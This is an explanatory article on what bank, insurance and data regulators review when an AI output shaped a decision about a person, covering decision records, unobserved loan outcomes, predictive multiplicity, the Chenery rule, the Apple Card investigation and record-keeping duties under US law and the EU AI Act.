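# What regulators look for when they review how an AI-assisted decision was made

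## What an examiner reviews when AI helped to make a decision

An examination is a regulator's inspection of a firm's records and controls, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The examiner asks for files, talks to staff, compares what the firm did with what the law and the firm's own policies required, and writes down what the firm must correct. More and more of those files concern AI-assisted decisions, meaning decisions about a person or case in which an AI output made, recommended or informed the result. For example, a bank may refuse a loan after a model scores the applicant, an insurer may turn down a claim that software marked as doubtful, or a compliance officer may close a fraud alert because a language model's summary made the payments look innocent.

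A regulator can examine a firm without a complaint or a suspected offence. It comes on a schedule or picks a topic to review, and the firm must show its records because it holds a licence or works in a regulated trade. A lawsuit, by contrast, begins when somebody claims an injury, and a court decides between the parties on the evidence they bring. A criminal investigation begins with a suspected offence. Investigators look for proof strong enough to convict, and the suspect may usually stay silent. An examination usually produces a finding, which is the examiner's recorded conclusion that something is deficient and that the firm must correct it. A serious finding can lead to a fine or a public order, and an examiner who sees signs of a crime can refer them to prosecutors, but many examinations end with only correspondence about corrections.

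In an examination, the burden is also on the firm, whereas in a lawsuit the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant did wrong. US state insurance regulators say this explicitly in a draft among the papers of the *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which the states write common tools. Under the draft, insurers "must demonstrate to regulators that appropriate risk-based oversight mechanisms are in place" and that those mechanisms work.

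### Who does the examining

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, and the Federal Reserve examines bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Bank of England supervises those in the United Kingdom.

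American insurers are regulated mainly by the states, whose insurance departments run two kinds of examination. In a financial examination, examiners check whether the insurer can pay its claims. In a market conduct examination, they review how it treats its customers, including disputed claim denials. The American Council of Life Insurers, an industry association, told the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in July 2026 that the two have different authorities, processes and objectives, and asked it to mark which questions about AI apply to each. For health coverage, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services audits the private insurers that run Medicare plans, and state departments examine many of the other health insurers.

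Data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL, oversee the use of personal data in any industry, so a refused loan may be reviewed by both them and the banking regulator. The data protection authorities tend to call their reviews audits or investigations. Medicines regulators call theirs inspections, and officials from the US Food and Drug Administration or from national agencies in Europe visit factories and clinical trial sites. They often review decisions about a case rather than a customer, such as whether a batch of tablets may leave the factory or whether a reported side effect counts as serious.

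### What the AI did: decide, recommend or inform

The information an examiner needs from a file depends partly on the AI system's role in the decision. The NAIC's draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questionnaires, contains usable definitions of three roles.

Automation means the system acts without human intervention. An insurer's software might read a claim for a cracked windscreen, check the policy and pay without anyone at the company looking at it. Augmentation means the system suggests an answer or gives advice to a human who is making the decision. The software might mark a water-damage claim for denial, and a claims adjuster then agrees or disagrees. Support means the system provides information without suggesting a decision or an action. It might condense ninety pages of medical records into one, which an underwriter reads before deciding whether to offer cover.

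The draft treats support as the mildest of these uses. When insurers count their models with a direct impact on consumers, they include those that automate or augment decisions, but not those that only support them. Support can still affect the outcome of a single case. If the one-page summary omits that the applicant's tumour was benign, the underwriter may refuse cover because of that omission, even though the system recommended nothing. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates the financial strength of insurers, told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that human review has to be meaningful for uses including medical-record extraction and claim summaries. He meant that the reviewer, the person who considers the AI output in a given case and can change the result, needs enough information, time and authority to question that result.

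Some newer products do not fit under one label. An AI agent, which works through a series of steps towards a goal and uses other software along the way, could look up a policy (support), propose a settlement (augmentation) and issue the payment (automation), all within one claim. Imsirovic advised letting the level of approval depend on the action, since looking up information differs from changing coverage or paying out money. An examiner can likewise classify the AI's role at each step. Imsirovic added that insurers' AI agents remain mostly in early pilots, in lower-stakes work such as answering common questions.

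### The whole programme and the single case

In a programme-level review, the examiner looks at a firm's AI policies, inventories and controls as a whole. The examiner wants to know which systems the firm runs, how it tests them, what its board hears about them, and who the accountable owner is, meaning the named manager who answers for a system and its use. In a case-level review, the examiner looks at how the firm reached one particular decision, such as the refusal one applicant received on 3 March, and asks for everything that went into it.

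An examiner needs to review both the policy and individual cases, because staff may ignore a good policy and an examiner can learn little about the forty thousand other files from one flawless file. Imsirovic told the regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He thought a company should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop, but they mostly say so in conversation, and he had not seen much documentation, which suggests why regulators might insist on seeing such a case. AM Best has no official process for gathering this information, so this is one analyst's impression from asking insurers.

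In a case-level review, the examiner works from the decision record, which is the stored evidence for one decision. It covers the input, configuration, output, reasons, human action and times. The table lists five questions about an invented loan refusal, in which a model gave the applicant a score of 612 and the bank's minimum was 620.

| | What the examiner asks | In the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
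| Input | What information did the system have? | The applicant earned $3,100 a month. The system received $1,300. |
| Configuration | Which model, rules and settings applied at that moment? | The bank had raised its minimum score from 600 to 620 the day before. |
| Repeatability | Does the same input give the same output again? | The bank runs the stored application again and gets 612. |
| Reasons | Did the grounds the bank gave really produce the result? | The refusal letter cites a short credit history. The low income figure did most of the damage. |
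| Reviewer | Who considered the output, and could that person change the result? | A loan officer confirmed the refusal but had no power to approve a score below 620. |

Each answer needs its own evidence. For the input, the examiner needs an input snapshot, which is an exact copy of the information the system received when the bank made the decision. The current customer database is not enough, because someone may have corrected the income since then. The configuration in force is everything that shaped the output at that time, including the model version, thresholds and rules. For a language model, it also includes the prompts, the settings and the sources the model searched. A replay runs the stored input through the stored configuration to check whether it produces the same output. The stated reasons are the grounds that the firm gave to the person affected or recorded in its own file.

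An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI output. The loan officer in the example could not override the output, so the case had no reviewer, even though a human was in the loop.

### Accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, reconstruction

The replay in the table succeeds, but the refusal is still based on an incorrect income. People who argue about AI decisions often confuse four words that this example helps to distinguish.

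Accuracy is how closely the output matches the truth. For a credit model, it is normally measured over many loans, as the share of applicants rated likely to repay who did repay. Whether a single refusal was accurate may never be known, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot repay it or default on it.

Explainability is how well people can understand why a model turned a given input into a given output. A scorecard that subtracts forty points for a low income is easy to explain, but a neural network with billions of numerical weights is much harder.

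Reproducibility means that the same input, under the same configuration, gives the same output again. A replay tests for it.

Reconstruction means showing from stored records how the firm reached a decision, without running the system again.

A firm can have one of these without another. The scorecard is fully explainable, but if the bank has overwritten the income field, nobody can reconstruct the decision on this applicant. A language model may word its assessment differently on every run, which makes the assessment hard to reproduce, but the bank can still reconstruct the decision if it kept the prompt, the assessment and the loan officer's note.

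The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators, consulted on sound practices for AI in finance. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the response from AEPROSER, the Spanish association of outsourcing companies, proposes that the Board's glossary separate explainability, which concerns a model's behaviour and logic, from "reconstructibility", which is an institution's ability to recover the chain that links data, models, decisions, oversight actions and accountable decision-makers. According to AEPROSER, a bank can lose that ability even if the model has not failed.

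A bank can buy software that explains its model's outputs and still have no copy of the data the model received when the decision was made. If the bank then enters the corrected income of $3,100 into that software, it gets a sound explanation of a decision it never made. This confusion seems common enough to justify a separate word, whichever one the Board prefers. A sceptic could object, with some justification, that the proposed term just means keeping records and that "traceability", which AEPROSER itself mentions alongside explainability and accountability, already covers it. The proposal is one trade association's comment and is not binding.

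### What bank examiners ask at present

Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders learn about current practice from published guidance and people who talk to reporters. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing three sources familiar with the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. The Daily Record ran the report, by Nupur Anand, as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. One of the sources said AI comes up in every bank examination. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the OCC did not respond.

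According to these sources, examiners ask banks to map out how they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, know-your-customer checks (which establish who a customer is) and sanctions screening. They ask what data a tool can reach, and whether it can use that data to infer information it isn't authorised to access. They want to see the guardrails that limit a model's behaviour and the "kill switch" that shuts a system down, and to know who has the authority to intervene. Many questions concern vendors, such as whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards, what the contingency plan is if something fails and, according to one source, whether the bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach in the vendor's system. Examiners ask these questions both in writing and in conversation. The agencies rely on existing rules for model risk, third-party risk and consumer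 protection, and for now they are gathering information more than restricting particular uses.

Nearly all of this is programme-level review. Only the question about authority to intervene comes close to the table above, and it covers who may step in, not who did so in a particular case. Bank examiners have also long reviewed single decisions by reading individual loan files, and nothing in the report suggests that they have stopped. The reported questions show what is new, which so far is mostly an attempt to find out where AI is being used.

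Later reports add some topics but don't change the overall findings much. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, added questions about Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and banks' ability to control increasingly autonomous systems. Pape reported that in September the umbrella group of the state banking agencies published questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for what most people call AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no new supervisory expectations for banks, but it includes a separate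 heading for "Documentation & Auditability", along with others on human control and accountability (OCC, 2026).

Insurance regulators are at a similar stage. Twelve states have piloted the NAIC supplement, some in examinations already planned and others as a separate questionnaire. The working group aimed to consider a final version at its autumn 2026 meeting. California, one of the twelve, is also asking insurers how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

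Published examples of a case-level review are harder to find. AEPROSER asked the Financial Stability Board to add one to its case studies. The example would follow a disputed credit, underwriting or fraud decision to the point where the institution has to explain and defend that one outcome before a supervisor or a court.

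## Why a correct outcome does not settle the review

A bank that cannot produce a full decision record may argue instead that the applicant was a bad risk, so the refusal was right. An insurer can argue the same about a denied claim, and a compliance officer about a closed fraud alert. If this defence worked, an examiner could skip the questions about inputs, configuration and reviewers and just check the results. There are several arguments against it, though they differ in strength and some apply only to certain decisions or institutions.

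### Outcomes that nobody observes

A refused applicant can neither repay nor default, so the bank cannot check whether the refusal was correct. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a recorded outcome. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in 2017, with bail as their main example. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other instances in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

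D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, the company could check it, because the officers had made the loan and the borrower had either repaid or defaulted. Where the model was more lenient, the officers had refused the loan, so there was no repayment record to check. A bad loan also loses the lender money, which shows up in its accounts, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant and goes unrecorded.

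Outcomes can be missing for most of the data. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications in 2012, 53,367 became loans, and the other 337,277 have no repayment outcome. Mansouri also gives an example of what such a gap can conceal, which goes roughly as follows. A lender accepts 250 of 1,000 applicants, and half of those 250 repay. One model predicts that everybody repays and another that everybody defaults, so each is correct for 125 of the 250 known cases. If all 750 refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is correct for 875 people and the second for 125. If all 750 would have defaulted, those totals are reversed, but the lender's records are the same in both cases.

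That example puts no limit on how refused applicants might differ from accepted ones, but real lenders know something about both groups. Many use reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. In simulations, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) recovered more than a fifth of the performance that a credit model lost to missing outcomes, by labelling only some of the refused cases. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), however, argues that data from a German bank do not determine the quantity that reject inference tries to correct. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. If none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants would be 1.7%, and if all of them would have, it would be 61%. Neither extreme is plausible, since the bank turned down the people it thought riskiest,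 but its repayment records alone cannot narrow the range.

Firms can do better by experimenting. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that works even though the outcomes of refused cases stay unknown. Suppose a lender randomly splits 2,000 applications into two equal groups. Officers decide the first group alone and approve 600 loans, of which borrowers repay 540. They decide the second group with AI recommendations and approve 650, of which borrowers repay 600. Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers approved 60 more of these people when they had the AI, so they wrongly refused about 60 fewer, although nobody knows how many they wrongly refused in either group. The same trial gives only a range for the difference the system would make if it decided alone, because the officers refused some people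 the system would have approved, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

Mansouri also suggests looking up hidden outcomes selectively. In tests on loans with known repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median 61% of the estimated ambiguity about a model's largest errors when the outcomes were selected by the method, and 16% when they were selected at random. This helps when the outcome exists somewhere, such as in another hospital's files, but not when a loan was never made, because there is no repayment to look up.

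A trial can support a claim about a programme, but in a case-level review the bank cannot prove that a particular applicant would have defaulted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that even programme-level figures may overstate accuracy if a firm computes them only from observed outcomes, which makes them weak evidence of compliance.

The argument is weaker for some other decisions. A second claims adjuster can determine from the same documents whether a policy covered a burst pipe. When a bank says a refusal was correct, it may also mean only that the refusal followed the bank's own rules, because the applicant scored 612 and the minimum was 620. An examiner can check that, but only with the input snapshot and the configuration in force at the time, which the defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

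### Average accuracy and the individual result

A bank can't show that a particular refusal was very probably right just by pointing out that its model is right 96% of the time, because another model with the same accuracy could have approved the applicant.

If two models each make yes-or-no decisions about the same 10,000 people and are each right 96% of the time, each makes 400 errors. If they make the same 400 errors, they agree about everyone. If they share 300 errors, they disagree about 200 people. If they share none, they disagree about 800, which is the maximum because two models that are both right or both wrong about a yes-or-no question give the same answer.

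*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) named this effect. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions for some of the same people. The paper also proves the general form of the limit above. If the best model has error rate R, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most a share 2R + ε of the cases, so the limit rises with the best model's error rate. In the example, R is 4% and ε is zero, so the limit is 8%, or 800 people.

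They also measured what happens in practice, using eight US datasets on whether defendants or released prisoners were arrested again or missed court. In one, drawn from the records behind the COMPAS risk score, a single competing model at most one percentage point less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for 17% of people. At least one such model gave a different prediction for 44% of people. This share ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. For predictions of violent crime, it was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among white people.

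The second measure can make matters look worse than they are. If 25 models are each 96% accurate and their errors never overlap, together they make 10,000 errors, one for each person. Everyone then has one model that disagrees with the rest, but the other 24 agree. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that reflects this level of agreement. Their conflict ratio is the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority about one person. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Everyone in this example has a ratio of 0.04, which is little cause for concern.

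To compute it, a firm trains many models with different settings and resampled training data, then keeps those that perform about as well as the best. The result depends on how large a gap in performance the firm allows. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues kept models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, a generous margin that tends to raise the amount of conflict.

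Newer evidence suggests the conflict can be modest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same answer for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. The disagreements clustered around the threshold between the two answers. Singh and Castillo think the models may have agreed more than those in earlier studies because they had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's score for progress in rehabilitation.

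For an examiner, the clustering matters more than the average. The applicant with 612 points against a minimum of 620 is near the threshold, where an equally good model is most likely to have produced a different decision. The 96% figure includes thousands of easy cases unlike this one. Models that agree on yes or no can also differ widely in the risk they estimate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two models that gave everyone the same yes-or-no answers but put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender or insurer that prices by risk would charge that person very different amounts depending on which model it used.

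A reviewer can keep some of this arbitrariness from affecting the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, and a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no score as a cut-off. By contrast, the loan officer could not approve anyone below 620, whatever else was in the application.

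Scholars disagree about how much any of this counts against a firm. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier description of the problem as a "crisis of justifiability", since a refused applicant can point to an equally accurate model that would have approved them. By contrast, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. A bank has to set a cut-off somewhere, and any cut-off will separate people who are nearly alike.

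The law is also unsettled. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues read this as a demand for evidence about individuals, though they acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify how to choose them. The Act's wording also covers groups of persons, so a provider could argue that separate figures for, say, older applicants are enough. Predictive multiplicity means that an average cannot replace evidence about the individual case. But it does not prove that a particular refusal was wrong, and an examiner should not treat it as a finding by itself.

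### A right result on a forbidden or irrelevant ground

Suppose a US bank refuses a woman credit because she is divorced, and a year later she goes bankrupt. The refusal saved the bank money, but her bankruptcy does not make it lawful. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains that US lenders may not consider an applicant's sex or marital status, although they may offer different terms to people whose creditworthiness differs.

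Comparing predictions with outcomes may not reveal the grounds for a decision. In the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found two scoring rules with the same error rate and almost identical predictions, but the rules treated age differently. One added half a point for being 25 or younger and subtracted 16.4 points for being 46 or older. The other added 10.3 points and subtracted 9.9 for the same age groups. US lending law restricts the use of age, so an examiner who saw the rules of two similar credit models could find them very different even if their accuracy reports looked the same.

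A decision based on an irrelevant ground can still be correct by luck. For example, software might summarise the payments of another customer with the same name, and the compliance officer might close the alert because those payments look innocent. If the right customer turns out to be honest too, closing the alert was correct, and it is hard to name anyone it harmed. The objection is that the same mistake will eventually clear a customer who is laundering money, so its force depends on whether the bank can find the mistake and stop it.

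### The Chenery rule: judging a decision on its stated grounds

In American administrative law, a court cannot uphold an agency's decision for a good reason that the agency did not use. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

A utility holding company needed approval to reorganise from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. The company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was reviewing their successive plans. Under the final plan, preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but ruled that they had breached a duty to the other shareholders. It made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.

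The Commission based its order on principles it believed courts had already laid down, but the Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such rule. The Commission's lawyers then offered another justification, based on the agency's long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The Court refused to consider this justification because the Commission had not relied on it when it made its decision, though the Court did not deny that it might have supported the order. Courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

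The Court contrasted this with its treatment of lower courts. If a lower court reaches the right result for a wrong reason, the higher court affirms it, since sending the case back to get the same result would be wasteful. Agencies are different because Congress has given them certain judgements to make, and a court that supplied a missing judgement would be doing the agency's job. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the rule does not apply to Congress either, as courts regularly uphold its laws on grounds it never stated.

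The rule binds US federal agencies when courts review their decisions. It doesn't bind private firms, so an examiner cannot cite it against a bank or an insurer. The rule would apply if a federal agency refused someone a benefit on an AI recommendation and its lawyers later devised a better reason for the court. Private firms may have duties under other laws to give customers the real reasons for certain decisions.

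What happened next gives some support to people who find the rule too formal. The Commission reconsidered, rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The managers had gained a four-year delay but no shares in the new company. In the first case, the U.S. Supreme Court (1943) had anticipated the complaint and insisted that it was "not enforcing formal requirements". Defenders of the rule can reply that the Commission had to think the question through and commit itself to an answer that other companies could read, though it is debatable whether this justified the delay.

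### Errors that reach other people

In the loan refusal from the previous section, the system received an income of $1,300 instead of $3,100. If a clerk typed the digits in the wrong order, the bank can correct one file. But if software misread a common type of payslip, the same error may have affected everyone who submitted one. The bank needs the input snapshot and the source document to tell which happened, and the same records for other applicants to trace the affected cases.

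If a bank's software wrongly halves applicants' incomes, some applicants will still get the right result, because a person with a very high income may qualify anyway. An examiner who opens only the files with bad outcomes will miss those cases. If the bad outcomes are mostly refusals, the error may never come to light, because nobody can observe whether a refusal was correct. This seems the most practical argument for reviewing correct decisions too, because it doesn't depend on a theory of fairness or a special rule of law. Even a bank that cares only about outcomes has the same reason to want a record of how each decision was made.

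A gap in the record is still different from a wrong decision. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that firms regularly practise rebuilding one recent case from their records. Bouzoukas argues that failing this drill shows a weakness in the firm's controls, which the firm should repair and test again, but does not prove wrongdoing. That seems right. If the bank has lost the input for a refusal, the examiner can record the loss as a finding but cannot infer that the applicant deserved the loan.

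### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple had launched the card that August, and Goldman Sachs, which issued it, made the credit decisions. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. Goldman Sachs reexamined both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

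That corrected two outcomes but left open whether the bank had discriminated against women in general. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks chartered in the state, investigated. It read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. Its examiners ran a regression analysis, which can compare men and women while holding factors such as income and credit history constant.

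The department looked for two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is deliberately using a forbidden characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, which is when a policy that looks neutral still produces unequal results for a protected group. The department found no evidence of either. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department of discrimination. The bank could name the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, and they appeared consistent with its credit policy. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit histories often differed, for example because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

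The department still criticised how the bank had treated its customers. The bank could explain its decisions to the regulator, but it had left the complainants confused. New cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, a rule the bank dropped after the publicity. The department also thought the bank seemed unprepared for a complex model to produce results that surprised people, and that internal launch deadlines had made this worse. Federal law required the bank to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit, so much of this criticism was about good practice rather than a breach of the law.

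As the department itself pointed out, income and credit history partly reflect past discrimination, so the statistical comparison of men and women with equal credit characteristics does not detect inequality already present in those characteristics.

### The case for judging by outcomes

Most loan applicants would prefer a badly documented approval to a well-documented refusal. The Apple Card investigation also shows why regulators need to examine outcomes. No single file could have shown whether women in general received worse terms, so the department needed the results of hundreds of thousands of applications. A regulator that read only individual records could have missed a disparity or seen one that did not exist.

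Records also cost money. A firm has to store inputs, keep old model versions and protect personal data that it might otherwise delete, and its staff spend time writing justifications instead of handling claims. Large banks can afford this more easily than small ones. Process rules can also reward the wrong work, since a firm that knows examiners will count documents can produce them just to pass. The Regulatory Review article describes a firm that can supply an ethics statement and a governance chart but not the record of how it handled one complaint. If that firm passes its examination, the paperwork has not helped its customers.

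These objections are strongest where the firm soon learns whether it was right, whichever way it decided.

| Decision | What the firm learns afterwards | How far outcomes can settle the review |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads the amount on a repair invoice | Staff can compare the reading with the invoice | Mostly, with regular samples |
| A model ranks fraud alerts, and staff investigate all of them | Usually whether each alert was fraud | Mostly, though delay can do harm |
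| An officer closes a fraud alert on the strength of an AI summary | Only the frauds that surface some other way | Poorly |
| An insurer refuses to cover a treatment | The result of an appeal, if the patient appeals | Partly |
| A bank refuses a loan | Nothing about repayment | Poorly |

For the invoice reader, a detailed record of every reading would probably waste money. The firm can draw a sample each month, count the errors and fix them, and an examiner can repeat the count.

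Judging a decision by its outcome fails when a refusal prevents anyone from learning what approval would have led to, and when the law forbids deciding on a particular ground whatever the result. It also works poorly for rare, serious errors. If a system wrongly denies urgent treatment to one patient in 50,000, an insurer may wait years for enough cases to show up in its statistics, which is too late to help those patients.

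The complaint about paperwork is a good reason to test records differently. If an examiner asks for the file on one real decision and checks whether the input, output and human action fit together, it is harder for a firm to pass by producing a policy document. Bouzoukas would also keep the file small and require it only where the AI output changed a consequential step. That reduces the paperwork, but someone has to decide in advance which steps are consequential, and a firm has an incentive to find few of them.

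Medicines regulators have long faced a similar dispute. Testing a tablet destroys it, so a factory can check only a sample of each batch. Inspectors therefore also examine how the factory made the rest.

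## What examiners can ask for and how they choose cases

American law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs, and state insurance laws give examiners similar access to an insurer's books and files. A bank would therefore struggle to withhold the file on a loan it refused, but the file may not contain anything useful unless rules required the bank to make the relevant records and keep them long enough. These rules are patchy for AI-assisted decisions. Some binding rules predate modern AI, and most of those that mention prompts or model versions are only guidance.

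### Record-keeping duties in law

For the refused loan, the most useful American rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any other recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. For most business loans the period is 12 months. A model's score or an AI-written summary seems to count as such information, though the rule is decades old and doesn't mention either. The rule does not clearly cover the model itself, so a bank could keep everything Regulation B requires and still not know which version of the model produced the score.

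The official commentary on Regulation B also lets a lender that decides mechanically, using only the items staff entered into the system, keep just those items and discard the rest of the written application. If the bank had refused the applicant on the score alone, it could have complied by keeping the wrong income of $1,300 and throwing away the form that showed $3,100. An examiner would then have an exact record of the inputs but no way to see that the income was wrong.

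Retention periods vary widely between industries. Private insurers that run Medicare plans must keep their records for ten years, and US drug makers must keep a batch's production records for at least a year after the batch expires. Banks must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years. But an officer who closes a fraud alert usually files no report, so the five-year rule doesn't cover the decision an examiner may most want to check.

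Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the firm that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that EU financial law already requires.

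These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't mention handling insurance claims. So a refused consumer loan is clearly covered, but a closed fraud alert is not, and a denied claim probably isn't either.

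A log that meets Article 12 may not be enough to reconstruct a single decision. Bouzoukas, in The Regulatory Review, describes the logging requirement as making automatic recording a prerequisite for traceability, which is fair for the system as a whole. But the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it. For other systems, the logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. A lender might record times and error codes, leave out the applicant's income, and argue that it had complied.

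Six months is also short, since an applicant who complains in the eighth month may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the log. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an examiner could have a full description of the system but no record of what it did in this applicant's case. Articles 14 (human oversight) and 86 (a person's right to an explanation) of the Act give firms further reasons to keep records, but neither sets a retention period.

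### Guidance on models and AI

From 2011 until April 2026, a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, shaped how American examiners reviewed banks' models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

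SR 26-2 covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. The credit model that gave the applicant a score of 612 is therefore in scope. The minimum score of 620 is arguably a fixed rule and so out of scope, even though the bank's decision to raise it from 600 turned an approval into a refusal.

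The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that summarises payments for a compliance officer, and the bank has to determine the controls through its own risk management. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems, and the answers may shape later expectations.

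The largest change for examiners is probably SR 26-2's statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote says the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, if an examiner discovers that a bank can't tell which model version it used in March, the examiner can't base a finding on SR 26-2 alone, but has to show that the gap broke a law such as Regulation B or led to an unsafe or unsound practice.

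Even a bank that follows SR 26-2 closely may have little to show about a single case. The guidance's short passage on documentation covers keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing models. Under the passage on inventories, banks should keep enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all models together. The OCC (2026) also rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models when it issued its version of the guidance.

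Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. There is a reasonable case for the policies, since guidance is advice and a bank that manages its models well in some other way has done nothing wrong. But if examiners can't criticise a missing record until its absence has caused danger or broken a law, they will often be too late to recover it.

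The framework the OCC gave its examiners in November covers part of what SR 26-2 leaves out, because the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI. Its sixteen components include permitted use, data governance, vendors, testing and internal audit. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that examiners should focus on the consequences of a mistake rather than on how sophisticated the model is. A simple agent that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

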